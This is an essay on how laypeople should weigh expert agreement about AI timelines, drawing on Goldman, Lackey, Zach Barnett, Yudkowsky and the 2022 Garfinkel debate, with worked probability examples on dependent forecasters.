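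Most readers of AI forecasts can't judge whether labour can substitute for compute in AI research. Even the forecasters who revised their dates in November 2026 couldn't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Telling readers to ignore the source and look at the argument therefore doesn't help them much.

Goldman says a layperson can instead consider how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them and how accurate they have been. On interests, he cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

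A critic could argue that the same applies to forecasters whose funders worry about AI, since much of the work those funders support would seem less urgent if AI were a century away. But Epoch published Erdil's and Barnett's long timelines with money from those funders, so the effect can't be as strong as it was for the drug companies. Rival forecasters also have interests. Mechanize's founders profit from automating work, and staff at AI companies profit from excitement about their products. Goldman advises preferring the expert without a conflict of interest, which is hard to do when nearly everyone has one.

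Goldman worried more about a bias shared by a whole research community, because a layperson who consults more of its members will encounter the same bias again. His example was a field that habitually exaggerates its evidence to attract funding. Surveys that include outsiders, such as LEAP, partly address this problem.

Alvin Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because time can turn an expert question into one that anybody can answer. In 2000 an ordinary person couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. People can already check forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue in this way. They can't check forecasts of takeoff until a takeoff has begun, and nobody has shown that forecasters who are accurate about the first kind of question are also accurate about the second. An outsider therefore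 has good reason to trust these forecasters about next year's benchmarks and less reason to trust them about takeoff. The same applies to forecasters outside the community, because the difference comes from the difficulty of the question.

Why forecasters believe something also matters when someone cites their belief as evidence for it. Klement discusses people who infer that historical Christianity is true because its truth would best explain why so many have believed it for so long. A critic can answer that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief at least as well. If the critic is right, the argument fails, though this doesn't show that Christianity is false.

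The critic of AI forecasters can reply in the same way to Williams's first ground, that many serious people hold the superintelligence perspective. They may hold it because the evidence led them there, or because organisations hired and promoted people who already held it, as the long-standing effective altruist quoted earlier suggested. The critic has to show that the second explanation is at least as good as the first, and a few impressions of office life are not enough. Even a critic who succeeds has not answered Williams's second ground, the trends and arguments.

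### What agreement is worth

Goldman's best-known example is a guru with slavish followers. Whatever the guru believes, the followers believe, so a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. He proved this with probability theory. Let H be a claim and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. Together they multiply the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

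The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand bracket is the weight Y's opinion adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the right-hand bracket are 100%, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears five forecasters endorse it. Each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning it is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the forecasters reached their views independently, the odds become 3⁵ to 9, or 243 to 9, which is 96%. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds become 3 to 9, which is 25%. Real groups are somewhere in between, depending on how much new evidence each additional forecaster adds.

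| Factor by which each of the other four multiplies the odds | Probability after all five agree |
|---|---|
| 3 (fully independent) | 96% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 1.5 | 63% |
| 1.2 | 41% |
| 1 (adds nothing) | 25% |

The difference between 96% and 25% comes entirely from how the five people arrived at their beliefs. A defender who dismisses that as irrelevant can't calculate how much evidence their agreement provides. This is the form of the homogeneity critique that can't be rebutted by calling it a genetic fallacy. It is the counterpart for yes-or-no claims of the earlier calculation of how many independent forecasters a group is equivalent to.

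Open disagreement shows that people are not slavish followers, but Goldman's proof also covers people who follow only some of the time. Suppose Y follows X only 80% of the time, or only 40%. If Y is equally likely to follow whether H is true or false, the right-hand bracket is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Members of a group can therefore disagree often and still add nothing when they agree, if their disagreements don't depend on whether H is true. If Y followed X 80% of the time when H was true and 40% when it was false, Y's agreement would double the odds on H.

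How much Erdil's agreement counts depends on whether he would have noticed if the case for short timelines were wrong. Goldman describes two ways an expert could test another expert's belief. The second expert might reach the belief independently, such as through a separate experiment, or might hear the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered and find that none works. Erdil did something like the latter. He knew the compute models, only partly trusted them, and moved his dates earlier when revenue and mathematics advanced faster than he had expected. His agreement that things are moving quickly is therefore stronger evidence than that of a colleague who started from the same model and trusted it, though nobody can reliably say how much stronger.

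Critics and defenders also disagree about who has the burden of proof. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman replied that experts in the same field are very often influenced by some third expert, even if they never influence each other. There is already public reason to doubt that AI forecasters are independent, because they comment on each other's drafts, use the same equation for software progress and take measurements from METR and Epoch.

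### Copying after checking

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey makes a related objection, which the philosopher Zach Barnett (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) explains in *Belief Dependence* with the example of a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, while Beth and Chad give another. A cheat who peeks at all three papers would go with the majority until learning that Chad copied from Beth.

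Lackey asks why Chad copied Beth. If he checked her working, his agreement adds some support to her answer. It also adds some if he only made sure that she was good at logic, because it's evidence that she is reliable. If he copied without thinking, he was less rational than the others, and his answer never deserved equal weight.

Lackey's point is correct, but vetting can add only a limited amount of evidence. Suppose Beth is either an expert who is right 90% of the time or a guesser who is right 50% of the time, and the cheat considers these equally likely. Her answer is then 70% likely to be right, for a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. If many careful people check her record and decide to follow her, the cheat can become sure that she is the expert, which raises the ratio to 90/10, or 9. For a claim that started at odds of 1 to 9, her answer would raise the probability to 21%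 without the vetting and to at most 50% with it, however many people had vetted her.

The forecasters' use of METR's estimate fits this pattern. Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo know the field well, so their willingness to rely on the estimate is good evidence that METR is competent, but it isn't further evidence about how fast Anthropic is progressing.

Zach Barnett's example shows that people's opinions can be dependent even when nobody copies anyone else. A woman named Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male. An observer should consider the two equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method. Barnett's general rule is that an opinion adds nothing if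 you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you had already heard.

Hanson is in roughly Dawn's position. He extrapolates from jobs and income, while most of the others start from effective compute. If the two approaches were equally reliable, adding more compute modellers shouldn't make anyone much more confident that Hanson is wrong. But they may not be equally reliable. Hanson badly underestimated what language models would earn, even though income was the measure he trusted. Compute modellers also have to choose uncertain settings, unlike the people in the chicken example, so each new modeller adds some information about those settings even if the method is the same.

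Barnett's rule also applies to the November convergence. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder were about two years apart, so nobody could have predicted one date from the other. Their agreement in November was therefore partly informative, but someone who knew their shared model and had read METR's report could have predicted much of it. That reader should give more weight to Mowshowitz's probability of a little under 50%, which would have been harder to predict from the model and the report.

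### A missing premise

Claiming that a group has overlooked something specific is different from judging its forecast by its origins. A critic might suspect that people who work on software underestimate how slowly hospitals or building sites change. Goldman mentions feminist philosophers who argue that a field may fail to gather certain evidence, or to see why it matters, if it excludes some viewpoints. Such an argument gives a good reason to look for a gap. Once the critic finds one, anyone can check it, and the forecasters' community no longer matters.

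GATE and the AI Futures Model both assume that AI can eventually do every task they cover. Readers can confirm this in the models' documentation, and an objection to the assumption is equally good whether or not a rationalist makes it. Rationalist-linked forecasters have raised many of the specific objections to these models. That is some evidence that the community can find its own mistakes, though it doesn't show how many are left.

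A critic who says only that the forecasters must have missed something is again saying that outsiders should trust them less. The critic may be right, but shouldn't expect a forecaster to answer an unstated objection.

### Yudkowsky on arguments and authority

The rationalist community's position on this comes largely from two short essays by Yudkowsky. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) he argues that the origin of a belief must matter, since we trust a chess computer's move only because we understand how the program searches for moves. The origin stops mattering when there is enough clear evidence, as there is for the ring structure of benzene, which Kekulé said came to him in a dream. Without such evidence, he thinks people should "pay attention to the original sources of ideas" and distrust those with suspect motives who can't present an independent argument. He considers an accusation about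 origins a fallacy only when it is presented as settling the matter even though other justifications exist.

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why an argument can replace trust in the person who makes it. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for part of the night. When the sprinkler is on, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. If you know only that it is night, the probability is 9%. If you know that it's night and that the sprinkler is on, it is 90% again. The night affected the pavement only through the sprinkler, so it tells you nothing more once you know about the sprinkler. In the same way, he argues, the truth of a claim affects what experts believe only through the evidence and arguments they have seen:

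P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Yudkowsky limits his advice to readers who can follow the argument. He adds that a good expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and may rely on intuitions that take decades to acquire. In the comments he suggested global warming as a case where his advice fails, because so many observations bear on it that someone who checks them alone will do worse than someone who picks an authority to trust. Another commenter, whom he addressed as Robin, objected that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but he thought people usually err towards trusting authority too much.

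AI timelines are a hard case for his rule. Anyone can check the arithmetic in the forecasters' models, so readers don't have to trust the forecasters about it. But many of the inputs are judgements, such as how much an AI must speed up coding to count as an Automated Coder, so the argument still depends partly on expert opinion.

Another example from the same essay, a roll of two dice, shows how this affects the formula. Seeing one die tells you nothing about the other unless you know the total. If the total is 7, a 6 on one die means the other shows 1. A forecaster's input resembles the total, because it combines what the evidence suggests with the influence of colleagues. Once you know the input, learning about the colleagues' influence tells you more about what the evidence suggests. So for judgement calls, inspecting the argument can make the forecaster's community more relevant.

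Kokotajlo published both the doubling time for coding uplift that the staff surveys implied and the longer one he used after deferring to colleagues, so readers who want his evidence without his colleagues' opinions can use the first. Most forecasters don't publish such adjustments, and many probably couldn't say how large theirs are. Yudkowsky's rule works well for published trends and equations, but readers still need to know who chose the settings that depend on judgment and whom those people listened to.

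### The dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

In June 2022 the community argued about this with Yudkowsky as the test case. He had recently written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, worried that newcomers would accept this because Yudkowsky had said it, and that others would then defer to the newcomers. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022), he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has spent a lot of time on the subject.

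He supported this with predictions that he openly described as cherry-picked:

- In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he apparently thought that his own small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In his 2008 debate with Hanson he pictured a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that then improved itself, with little need for computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

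Garfinkel noted that Hanson made a mistake in the same debate by praising Cyc, a project to write common knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had set out his arguments at length, so critics should refute those rather than attack his credibility. The commenter feared that a community that accepts such attacks would stop judging arguments on their merits. Garfinkel roughly agreed. He said it would be a bad sign if highly engaged people gave track records more than about a fifth of the space they gave to arguments, and noted that he had also published critiques of the arguments. But someone with no background in chemistry and ten hours to learn about nanotechnology risk might sensibly spend most of that time finding out what different people believe and how far to trust them. Another reader added that people often cite an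 expert's probability because they have no argument of their own, and in that case questioning the expert's judgement is a direct objection.

Garfinkel has the stronger argument in this exchange, though a limited one. His post is about how much outsiders should trust a source, and it doesn't claim that Yudkowsky's conclusion is false. The commenter's rule is good for people who can assess the arguments, and Garfinkel never told them to stop doing so. He later conceded that he had done too little to weigh Yudkowsky's misses against his long experience and original contributions, so the post was better evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability than about exactly how much weight to give him.

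The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected for a different reason. He thought that people who break new ground will always have a mixed record, and that the best reason to defer to them is to learn which ideas to take seriously. He thought their exact probabilities mattered less. He also warned against rewarding people who publish opinions they have already averaged with everyone else's. Such people look well calibrated, so others defer to them without getting an independent opinion.

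Ngo's warning also applies to anyone who averages forecasts. If five forecasters have already moved towards each other before publishing, the average counts the same opinions several times. The problem would be smaller if each published two numbers, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also takes the others' forecasts into account.

His claim that exact probabilities matter less is harder for funders to accept. One critic in the thread gave the example of work to prevent engineered pandemics that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, that work matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the work loses less than half its value. A funder choosing between pandemic and AI work therefore has to decide whose estimate to use.

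Yudkowsky's own advice applies to what Garfinkel found. He wrote that when people come to distrust a source, they should doubt every idea that grew from it, without rejecting those ideas outright, and should be "extremely suspicious" if they still believe its early suggestions. Anyone who has given up the basement scenario of 2008 should therefore re-examine the belief that AI will improve itself very fast inside one company. METR's report on Anthropic, which does not depend on the 2008 debate, is a reason to keep that belief in some form. But the report covers only a doubling of speed, so belief in a faster explosion still depends heavily on models and judgement.

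### Applying the test to sceptics

Yudkowsky also advised people to be suspicious of accusations about a belief's origins when they dislike the belief. Critics of the rationalists can apply this advice to themselves by asking the same questions of economists, superforecasters and sceptical academics.

Calling a forecast of 2.5% growth false because economists made it would be a fallacy, and so would calling long timelines false because people at Mechanize find their work exciting. Outsiders have mixed reasons to trust the sceptics. Superforecasters have excellent records on short-range world events but badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Williams contrasts them with Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. That comparison somewhat favours the rationalists, because it sets one of their most successful forecasters against the typical superforecaster.

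Agreement among sceptics should be discounted in the same way. Many economists start from the same history of steady growth, just as the millions in Zach Barnett's example all watch the chicken strut. Sceptics also share a premise Williams calls default scepticism: crazy things rarely happen, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He is sympathetic to it, and it's a sensible place to start. But it is one consideration however many people repeat it, and it depends on treating AI as just another technology.

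Selection affects both sides. Garfinkel suspected that people who study AI risk lean towards overestimating it, presumably because those who find the risk implausible rarely make a career of it. For the same reason, many people who dismiss the risk have never studied it closely. Goldman thought a layperson should not side with creationists over evolutionary biologists just because there were more creationists, and the number of people on each side is no better a guide to AI risk.

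Discounting only one side can distort an estimate more than discounting neither. Suppose a claim starts at 10%, five rationalist-linked forecasters endorse it and five sceptics reject it. Each endorsement multiplies the odds by 3, each rejection divides them by 3, and within each group four people copied the fifth. Counting each group as one opinion leaves the probability at 10%, as does counting all ten people separately. Counting the forecasters as one opinion and the sceptics as five lowers it to about 0.1%, and doing the reverse raises it to 90%.
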